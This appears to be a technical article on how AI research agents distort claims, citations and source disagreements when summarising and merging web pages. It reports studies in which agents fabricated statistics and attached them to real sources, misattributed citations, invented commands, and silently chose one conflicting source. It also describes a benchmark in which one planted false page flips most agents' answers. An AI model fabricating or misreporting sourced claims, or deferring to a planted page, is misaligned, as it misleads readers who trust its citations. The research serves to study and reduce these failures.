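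A fair quote in its full context can still support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On a set of questions built around common misconceptions, they marked 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both true and informative.

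### What paraphrases lose

A paraphrase can avoid dangling pronouns, since the model writes complete new sentences, but it is more likely than a quotation to lose qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action.

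In one case, the original conclusion was that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A LLaMA model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added "safe", which wasn't in the original conclusion.

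The researchers also tried telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

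The warning made broad conclusions more likely for every model except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds across all the models. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this. Reducing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, worked better, with the odds 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Tongyi's page-reading tool runs at 0.7, so a lower setting would be easy to try.

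On full medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with summaries of the same articles by people who summarise research for a living. These experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions.

These counts overstate how often a summary would seriously mislead someone. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" was enough to count, and the researchers did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, but the problem has not gone away. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most of the models tested tended to make claims sound more certain when rewriting them. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model turned a radiologist's tentative reading of a scan into a firm conclusion. In scientific text, most of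 the change came in the first rewrite, so an agent that paraphrases each page only once would not avoid it. In medical text, the changes built up with each further rewrite.

### When to quote and how much

Quoting makes most sense where a small change in wording would change the claim. Examples are definitions, legal and medical instructions, tentative findings, figures for a particular group or period, and anything another source disputes. For background and explanations spread over a long page, a paraphrase is shorter and easier to read, and a lost qualification usually does less harm. If the agent stores the original passage with the paraphrase, a later stage can still compare the two.

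Some claims have no suitable quote. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which is unlikely to appear in any short passage. Supporting it would mean going through the occupations of every president. For such a claim, an agent has to cite several passages and explain how the conclusion follows from them.

A quote should be the shortest unbroken passage that contains the claim, its subject and any conditions attached to it. That usually means at least a full sentence, and often the one before it as well. When Slobodkin and colleagues extended partial-sentence quotes to full sentences, their automatic measure of support improved. They quoted roughly 50 to 75 tokens of source text, or about two sentences, for each sentence of the answer. These quotes were short enough to cut checking time by around half.

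A simple test is to read the quote without the page and check whether it is clear who or what it describes, when, and under what conditions. "Output per hour rose 4%" fails because it leaves out the departments and the trial. The full sentence from page A includes both but has no date, so the agent should store the report's date with it.

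## Combining summaries from many pages

Suppose a claim passes through four stages on its way from a web page to the finished answer, and each stage keeps it intact 95% of the time. If the stages fail independently, the chance that the claim survives all four is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

A report with 100 claims would then contain about 19 damaged ones, even though no stage had an error rate above 5%. A claim should count as intact only if both its wording and its citation are preserved, because a stage can damage either one while keeping the other.

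Real systems can do better or worse than this calculation. Stages vary widely in reliability, and a bad note does no harm if the orchestrator never uses it. Failures also aren't independent. If every stage damaged the same 5% of claims, perhaps because those claims were hard to summarise, 95% would survive. But one error can also cause others, which makes the result worse.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed six deep research agents from planning to final report, on 100 questions chosen because they tended to produce errors. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, later errors appeared to build on some of the earlier ones, and more than 57% of those earlier errors came in the first third of the work. The researchers inferred these links from whether one claim followed from another, so the earlier error may not have caused the later one.

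They also separated fabricated claims, which no retrieved page supports, from misattributed claims, which are supported by a retrieved page other than the one cited. In OpenAI's agent, 14.6% of claims were fabricated and 7.5% were misattributed. In Salesforce's open-source agent, the figures were 10.6% and 21.4%, so it more often found supporting information but cited the wrong page for it.

### What repeated editing does to a document

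*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives when a model edits it many times. The paper uses pairs of instructions that should cancel out, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A program written for each type of document scores how closely the result matches the original, ignoring harmless changes such as 200 g becoming 0.2 kg.

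The researchers ran ten pairs of edits in a row on documents from 52 professional fields. The table gives the results for the three strongest of the 19 models. The third column shows what the score would have been if every pair had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Expected after 20 at that rate | Actual score after 20 | Runs with a sudden loss of 10 points or more |
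|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

On average, these models damaged about 25% of the content, less than simple multiplication predicts. Between 81% and 86% of the damage came from losses of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits, while many other edits left the document almost unchanged. An average error rate therefore doesn't reliably indicate how damaged any one document is.

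Several conditions that hurt performance are common in web research. GPT 5.2 did worse at splitting and merging than at local changes to the text. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Its input in the main test included files on related topics that the edits didn't need, and removing them raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8. The strongest models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, so their errors left no visible gap.

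This chain was much longer than a research agent's, and an agent that condenses pages is supposed to leave things out. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test with limited human checking between steps, and notes that production systems can reduce the damage by adding checks. Newer models probably do better too, since scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, whose tested versions were 16 months apart.

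Even a short chain can change a fact, at least with a small model. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly translate English news into Thai and back. In one story, slabs fell off a lorry, "writing off a passing car worth £50,000". After two round trips (four translations), the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten round trips, a bus had been fined $50,000. Of the six languages tested, Thai caused the fastest loss of facts and French caused very little. A stricter prompt and a lower temperature reduced the drift.

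### Testing one stage at a time

Hirsch and colleagues looked at where research agents lose a claim or its citation, which these experiments don't show. They studied the three open-source systems that ranked highest on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

Their basic test takes one sentence and compares it with what the agent that wrote it had received, not with the original web pages, so an agent that accurately repeats an earlier mistake passes. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, first decides whether the sentence needs a citation at all. If it does, the test has five steps:

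1. Find the support. The judge copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. A program checks that the copies are exact, and the judge checks that together they cover the sentence. If they cover only part of it, or there are none, the sentence is an unsupported statement.
2. Identify the citations that belong to each passage. These may be in a neighbouring sentence.
3. Set aside the passages without citations and check the support again. If the remaining passages don't support the sentence, the agent has relied on uncited input.
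4. Identify the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is a missing citation.
5. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence, and check the support one last time. If it fails, the sentence has incomplete citations. Otherwise it passes.

Step 5 keeps a passage only when C_p ⊆ C_s, where C_p is the set of citations on the passage and C_s is the set on the sentence. The test stops at the first failure, so an invented sentence without a citation counts only as unsupported.

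| Error (and the paper's name for it) | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsupported statement ("hallucination") | AI-Q's orchestrator wrote about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety and included two points that weren't in its inputs |
| Reliance on uncited input ("uncited input reliance") | It explained how to inspect a model that manages investments, using a researcher's passage that had no citation |
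| Missing citation ("uncited output") | It paraphrased a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but dropped the note's link to the letter |
| Incomplete citations ("insufficient citations") | A researcher agent wrote that PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release that doesn't contain the percentage |

An unsupported statement can still be true. In the food-safety example, the cited page discusses some of the points missing from the orchestrator's inputs, so they may have come from the model's training.

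The test can also miss a lost qualification, because the judge's top rating requires only that "most information" in the sentence has support. A note that reports the council's 4% rise but omits "in the 12 of 17 departments that completed the trial" might therefore pass.

To check the automatic method, two people each labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled their disagreements. The method gave the same label as the people 76% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The first two people had a kappa of 0.71 with each other before their disagreements were settled. The method and the people also agreed on the supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. The error rates below are approximate, because the method and the people disagreed on about one label in four. The check also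 covered only one of the three systems.

### Single pages and merged notes

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions and tested up to ten sentences per stage for each question. They used a simpler test for extracts, checking whether the page supported the extract or copying it had removed necessary context.

| System | Stage | Model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Extracts from single pages | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
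| AI-Q | Notes on all results for a query | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Extracts from single pages | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Notes on single pages | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
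| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Notes on single pages | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Error rates were by far the lowest for work on a single page, whether the output was an extract or a note. AI-Q's search service wrote notes covering only the top three results for a query, and 62.0% of the sentences tested from those notes had an error. Writing notes in the model's own words is therefore not the main problem. MS-Agent's single-page notes had fewer errors than its extracts, though the two were tested differently.

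Model strength can't explain the whole pattern. MS-Agent used its weakest model, GPT-5 nano, to write the single-page notes, and that stage had the fewest errors of any stage. TrajectoryKit used the same model throughout, and its error rate rose from 14.9% on single pages to 92.5% in the final report. Strength probably matters too, since TrajectoryKit's single-page notes had many more errors than MS-Agent's. But TrajectoryKit's model read up to 200,000 characters of a page, compared with 50,000 for MS-Agent's, so the longer input could also explain that difference.

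The type of error also changed from stage to stage. In AI-Q, unsupported statements made up 79% of the researcher's errors but only 31% of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, they made up 92% of the researcher's errors and none of the orchestrator's. Hirsch and colleagues think the likely reason is that both systems use stronger models for the orchestrator. They caution that they did not separate the effect of the model's strength from that of the stage, which would require running the same system with the same model in every role.

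### Tracing errors back from the final report

Many of the notes in these samples never reached a reader, so Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors that did by working backwards from the final report. They checked each sentence that needed a citation against the system's saved copies of the web pages it cited. When a sentence failed, they ran the single-stage test on the agent that wrote the final report. If that agent had made an error, they attributed the failure to it and stopped. If not, they followed the supporting passages to the agent that had written them and repeated the test, until they found an error or reached an original page.

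Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's researcher caused only 14.8% of that system's errors, although its error rate was more than twice the orchestrator's.

AI-Q's orchestrator introduced errors into 30.9% of the sentences it wrote, and those errors made up 84.7% of all the errors in the report. In a report of 100 sentences, for example, the orchestrator might introduce errors into 31, and another six might contain errors inherited from the researcher. The orchestrator would then be responsible for 31 of the 37 errors, or 84%. Every sentence in the report passes through the orchestrator, and no later stage corrects its mistakes, whereas many of the researcher's mistakes are in notes that the orchestrator leaves out.

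The rules for assigning blame also attribute some shared errors to the orchestrator alone. If both agents made an error in the same claim, the backward search stops at the orchestrator before reaching the researcher. If the researcher leaves out a citation and the orchestrator uses the passage anyway, this counts as the orchestrator's error because it relied on uncited input. Better notes from the researcher could therefore prevent some of the errors attributed to the orchestrator.

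About 70% of the errors AI-Q's orchestrator made involved citations, and the rest were unsupported statements. For MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99% involved citations, partly because the final report sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which a reader can't open. In contrast, 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors were unsupported statements. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source. Its reports still got quality scores competitive with MS-Agent's, so a report can have very poor sourcing despite a good general quality score.

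Some errors start early and reach the final report. In one AI-Q run, the search service's note on a new US Space Force office included a commitment to put tracking data into shared databases, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the search service's links. The orchestrator then summarised the researcher's work accurately, so the final report cited real articles that don't mention the commitment.

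A later stage can also make an error harder to spot. In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for Google's Kubernetes service, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator kept the citation but reduced the procedure to a vague mention of scheduled limits "via managed capabilities", leaving out the commands that a reader could have tested.

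### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q separately on all 50 English questions in the benchmark. The first gave the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without citations. The figures after each ± are standard errors, which indicate how much a result might vary by chance.

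| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The original system's recall is higher here than the 58.7% in the tracing study because that figure comes from only the first 20 of these questions. The difference doesn't mean the system improved.

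Both changes need few resources and did not noticeably lower quality, so they are worth trying. The evidence that they raise recall is weaker than it may look in the table, because the gain of about five points is not much larger than the standard errors. The gain in precision from using extracts is somewhat clearer. With either change, about three in ten statements that needed a citation still lacked full support.

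The instruction mainly made the orchestrator attach citations more often. Missing citations fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. Incomplete citations and reliance on uncited input therefore made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The other change removed text. AI-Q's orchestrator had already been getting the extracts at the end of each researcher's note, and the new version dropped the note. An earlier study, Ou and Lapata's *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), found that keeping both can work better. It used court files and novels of more than 100,000 tokens. The usual method splits such a document into pieces, summarises each one, then merges the summaries in rounds until one is left. This can amplify errors, because later rounds never return to the source.

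Ou and Lapata tried using passages from the document at each merge, either alongside the summaries or in place of them. With Llama 3.1 models, using both most often gave the best results. Passages alone gave the largest gains on the two measures that compare a summary with its source, but the summaries helped the models cover the whole document. These results may differ from AI-Q's because of the quality of the notes. AI-Q's researcher had an error rate of 70.8%, so dropping its notes removed many errors. A system with accurate notes might do better to keep them and attach the passages.

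Dividing the work by subject instead of by phase can also reduce handovers. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that agents lose context at each handover when they split a task into phases such as planning, building and testing. It recommends giving each agent a part that needs little information from the others, such as the Asian or the European market. This advice is based on the company's experience, not on measured citation error rates. One agent still has to combine the others' findings at the end.

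### A bad merge and a good one

In the four-day-week example, suppose the merging stage receives an accurate note on each page. The note on page A gives the 4% rise in 12 of the 17 departments, the note on B gives 4% without naming any departments, and the note on C gives the 1% rise across all 17, with its interval.

A bad merge turns these into "The trial raised productivity by 1% to 4%" and cites A and B. The orchestrator copies the sentence and its citations into the report. A reader who opens the two pages will find the 4% figure on both, but won't find 1% on either.

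Working backwards, the judge would first apply the single-stage test to the orchestrator and find no error, because its sentence and citations match the merged note. At the merging stage, the judge would find that the 1% came from a passage citing C, which the sentence doesn't cite. The error is therefore incomplete citations, introduced at the merging stage.

Adding C would correct the citations but not the sentence. It would still present results for different departments as one range and hide the possibility that productivity didn't change or even fell. B would also still look like independent evidence. The test might not reveal any of these problems, because both numbers have a source.

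A good merge groups the findings without blending them:

| Finding | Departments covered | Source to cite | Extract to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour rose 4% | The 12 of 17 that completed the trial | A, council report, March 2025 | The full sentence with the figure and the departments |
| Estimated rise of 1%, interval from -2% to +4% | All 17 | C, university evaluation, January 2026 | The passage with the estimate and its interval |
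| No separate finding | Not stated | None; B draws on A | The sentence that credits the council, if there is one |

The orchestrator can check the wording against the extracts, though a word-for-word match wouldn't show that the selection was fair. It could then write "Output per hour rose 4% in the 12 of 17 departments that completed the trial", citing A, followed by "A later university evaluation of all 17 departments estimated a 1% rise, with a 95% interval from -2% to +4%", citing C. Each sentence has one source, so an editor can move or delete either without affecting the other's citation.

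This only works if C is included in the merge. Zhan and colleagues grouped the passages that agents had retrieved by similar content. Among the most relevant groups, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. Agents are therefore more likely to omit a finding that appears on one page than one that several pages repeat, even if those pages all took it from the same report.

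The table takes more space than a one-line summary, and the orchestrator still has to explain how the findings relate. If it adds that the university's lower estimate includes five departments that the council's figure leaves out, that sentence should cite both A and C.

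## Answering when sources disagree

Pages on the same question differ for several reasons. One may be older than another, one may be wrong, they may measure different things, or the experts may disagree. Each reason calls for a different answer, so an agent has to find out why its sources differ before it writes. A careful version of the procedure has five steps:

1. Align the claims. Restate what each page contributes in the same form: what was measured, the value, the group or place, and the date.
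2. Check that the claims concern the same thing, date and population.
3. Trace each claim to the evidence behind it, and group the pages that share an origin.
4. Classify any difference that remains.
5. Choose the form of the answer to suit that class.

Reading the full articles can be enough to resolve some conflicts. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955, which an agent that read only the snippets would see as a dispute. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the start of different divisions of the company and the release of its first cars.

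### How a disagreement disappears

Suppose an agent condenses each of the four-day-week pages separately. It writes "productivity rose 4%" in its notes on A and B, and "productivity rose 1%" in its note on C. The merging model keeps the majority view, so the answer becomes "Productivity rose 4%", with citations to A and B. This answer omits the university's result, but its citation recall and precision are still perfect.

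Many automatic checks would miss this too. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, point out that common measures treat all the documents as one body of text, so a claim passes if any document supports it. Their method compares each claim with each document separately. If D⁺ is the set of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the set that contradict it, the claim is in conflict when neither set is empty. The severity of the conflict is

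|D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

If documents A and B support the claim "Productivity rose 4%" and C contradicts it, the formula gives 1/3. B only repeats A, and leaving it out would give 1/2. Because the formula counts documents, copies can make a conflict look milder than it is.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method found 90% of the conflicts in a set of 2,293 test cases, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. It needs a lot of computation because it compares every claim with every document. Giving the judge all the documents at once is faster, but Liu and colleagues warn that models then tend to merge or overlook contradictory details. A model that merges sources into one answer also receives all the documents at once.

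To keep the disagreement, the notes have to carry enough to explain it:

| | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Output per hour rose 4% | "productivity rose 4%" | Productivity rose 1%, interval -2% to +4% |
| Departments | The 12 of 17 that completed the trial | Not stated | All 17 |
| Date | March 2025 | April 2025 | January 2026 |
| Origin of the evidence | The council's own report | Page A | The university's evaluation |
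| Relation to the other pages | Covers fewer departments than C | Repeats A | Covers five departments that A leaves out |

A model can fill in most of the first four rows while reading one page. The last row requires comparing pages, so it belongs to the merging stage. That stage should keep a finding even if it appears on only one page.

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research tasks, includes similar records for its reference answers. Each record lists the type of every source, from official filings down to blogs and forum posts, and marks the sources as consistent, divergent or single, with a note on the cause if they diverge. Two annotators also sorted 500 failed answers by type of error. They classed 18% of the four strongest models' failures, and 14% of the other models', as "silent source choice". The name suggests that the model picked one of several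 conflicting sources without telling the reader.

### Five categories and the answer each calls for

Cattan and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, proposed the classification that later work has mostly used. They took questions from existing data sets known to produce conflicts, ran them through Google and kept 458, with an average of 9.2 results each. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each question independently and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the agreed labels.

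| Category | Questions | Example | What the pages contained | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" | A direct answer, with no suggestion of doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make the bus faster; a study found driving twice as fast in the US | A combination of the answers, not presented as a debate |
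| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | A few small studies found benefits; another page advises people with diabetes against it | A neutral account of the debate and each side's view |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 and 38 | The most recent figure, with older ones mentioned if useful |
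| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017 and 30 May 2017 | The correct date only |

The annotators separated complementary information from real conflicts by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the pages. The wrong *Prison Break* date is easy to explain because another page gives 30 May as the end of the season.

The mix of categories reflects how the researchers chose the questions, so it doesn't show how often ordinary searches turn up conflicts. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which searches for a quarter of the questions returned contradictory evidence, even though the questions were unambiguous.

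Cattan and colleagues scored answers in three ways. Factual grounding is the share of factual sentences that the search results support. Answer recall is whether the response includes the correct answer, and it applies only to the 228 questions with a single correct answer. Expected behaviour is whether the response takes the form expected for the question's category. A judge model assessed expected behaviour and agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples.

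A response can do well on one of the three scores and poorly on another. One model was asked how many people had been on the International Space Station. It answered that 258 people had visited as of May 2022 and added that "other sources" put the number above 260. Both statements had a source, but the response presented the figures as conflicting when the first was just out of date. A better response gave 279 as of March 2024 and labelled the other numbers as earlier counts.

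The researchers compared four prompts: a plain request for a cited answer, a two-step version in which the model first names the category, a version that asks for the category and the answer together, and one that supplies the correct category. These are the expected-behaviour scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned on:

| Category | Plain request | Model names the category first | Category and answer together | Correct category supplied |
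|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 94.7% |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 90.1% |
| All questions | 68.3% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 89.3% |

With the plain request, 96.2% of the model's factual sentences had support and its answer recall was 90.8%, so its main weakness was the form of its answers. When opinions or research conflicted, it tended to give only one view, or several while strongly favouring one. Naming the category first roughly doubled the score on these questions.

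Even the correct category helped much less with outdated pages and misinformation. If the category is conflicting opinions, that largely determines the form of the answer, but if it is outdated information, the model still has to work out which page is out of date.

### What newer tests add

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 406 questions from the same benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the category correctly 70.0% of the time, up from 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving the newer model more time to think lowered its score to 66.7%.

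The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, write answers with and without a category. Two judge models scored them:

| Category given to the writer | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge: Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.8% |

Cattan and colleagues had scored the same writer, also with thinking off, at 65.7% without a category. Khatri and colleagues attribute the gap to a more generous judge, and the hosted model may also have changed. On conflicting opinions, their first judge scored the plain answers at 82.4% and those written with the correct category at 97.1%. The 36.2% from 2025 therefore shouldn't be read as a fixed property of the model. The correct category helped under both judges, but a predicted one helped under only one. Neither judge saw the search results, and the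 test did not include a newer model as the writer.

Some of the errors concern dates. Removing every date from the search results did not significantly change how well any system classified the conflicts, which suggests that the models recognise old pages by their wording, such as the word "former". This is consistent with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that models respond only modestly to a changed date. A merging stage should probably compare the dates explicitly instead of assuming that the model will.

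Telling a model to be balanced seems to achieve little. Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting pages on 100 contentious topics and asked for short reports. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, 51.3% of the claims were supported by one document and contradicted by another. Asking it to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this to 50.4%, and giving it detailed rules lowered it to 50.2%. This is partly due to a flaw in the measure, which splits "A reports X; B reports Y" into two one-sided claims and penalises both, although readers often need that kind of sentence.

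Telling the model which of its claims conflict worked better than telling it to weigh the evidence. On a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 84.9% with ten search results, 86.8% with an added instruction to weigh the evidence, and 89.0% when it was given the detected conflicts and answered again. Where the method found a conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

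In one of the failures, the model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first chose the correct option, that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but switched answers because several pages stated that chewing it is also illegal.

### Hedging when the sources agree

Models can also make the opposite mistake and report a disagreement that doesn't exist. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of the failed responses and found that models often expressed doubt, or listed several possible answers, on questions with no conflict or with one current answer. Prompts that ask about conflicts can encourage this. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on questions without a conflict fell from 78.4% to 74.7% when it named the conflict category before answering, and to 71.0% when it named the category and answered in one step.

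Sources often seem to disagree when they differ only in precision, as with "April 1912" and "10th April 1912", or when they answer different questions. For "Where do peaches come from?", some results give China as the origin and one praises the peaches from a farm in California. A response that weighs China against California is wrongly treating a recommendation as evidence of where peaches originated.

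A reader who sees "sources differ" on every answer can't tell which disagreements matter. A sensible rule is for the agent to report a conflict only when it can name the two incompatible claims and the page each came from. Otherwise, it should give the direct answer.

### Counting sources that share an origin

Agreement between pages is evidence only to the extent that the pages could have been wrong independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim starts at even odds and each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the probability to about 96%. If two of the reports are copies of the third, the odds are only 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

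Copies are common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017–2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. This is probably an underestimate, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many copies. In 150 matched pairs, the most common links were agency stories (52) and shared ownership (40). Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

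The same study tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. It showed each model 80 false claims about invented people, backed by one or more invented news reports:

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
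| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models accepted far more claims when they saw copies, and the note had no significant effect on them. For the Gemini models, the rise from one report to three copies could be chance. The note helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but without it the model accepted every false claim that came in three different wordings. None of these models is current. They also had no other way to judge the claims, which were about people who don't exist, while an agent on the web can at least look for a credit line.

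Comparing texts isn't enough to find copies. The detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten, so agents need to trace the evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for identifying each page's evidence root, which is where its support for the claim ultimately comes from. Reposts, stories based on the same press release, and paraphrases with no new fact-gathering share a root, while pages based on separate interviews, measurements or data sets have different roots.

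Counting each original source once is a good default, but it can discard evidence. If three reporters interview the same official separately, their stories share a source, but each can correct what another misheard. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) simulated reports that came from the same source but erred independently. In all 744 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave practically the same answer as a calculation that used only the first report from each source, so they ignored the information in the others.

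The problem also arises inside a research system. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model, document collection or search tool may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages suggest. If three subagents all return the council's 4%, the lead agent still has only one finding.

### Choosing which page to believe

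When two pages really do contradict each other, the agent has to choose between them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) introduced an early data set for studying this choice. It pairs contentious yes/no questions, such as "Is unlimited vacation time beneficial for employees?", with web pages that support each side. Cattan et al. and Liu et al. both reused its questions.

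Models do take account of who is speaking. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or organisation. They measured how the probability of choosing the first table's value changed when each table had a named source:

preference = P(first value | sources named) − P(first value | no sources named)

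Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. All of them favoured sources with more readers or followers. These preferences are reasonable but weak, since repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse them. An agent that finds one official page and five posts with the same rumour might answer with the rumour.

A source's credibility also depends on the claim. A council is an authority on how many departments finished its trial, but it is less credible on whether the trial succeeded, because it has an interest in that success. The strongest reason to prefer a page is usually that it contains the original measurement or record, which other pages only report.

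### When the wrong answer is the easy one

*DRNoise* (2026) tests whether agents check a convenient statement against such records. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No page names the supplier, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records, which lead to Brindle Components. A second set of records, covering invoices and gate arrivals, leads to the same answer.

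The researchers ran each task twice. The second time, they added one page, in this case a short trade review that named Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. The question and all the true records stayed the same.

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
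| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only the tasks that a model had shown it could solve without the false page. Qwen3-32B had few correct answers to lose, so its small drop isn't a sign of strength.

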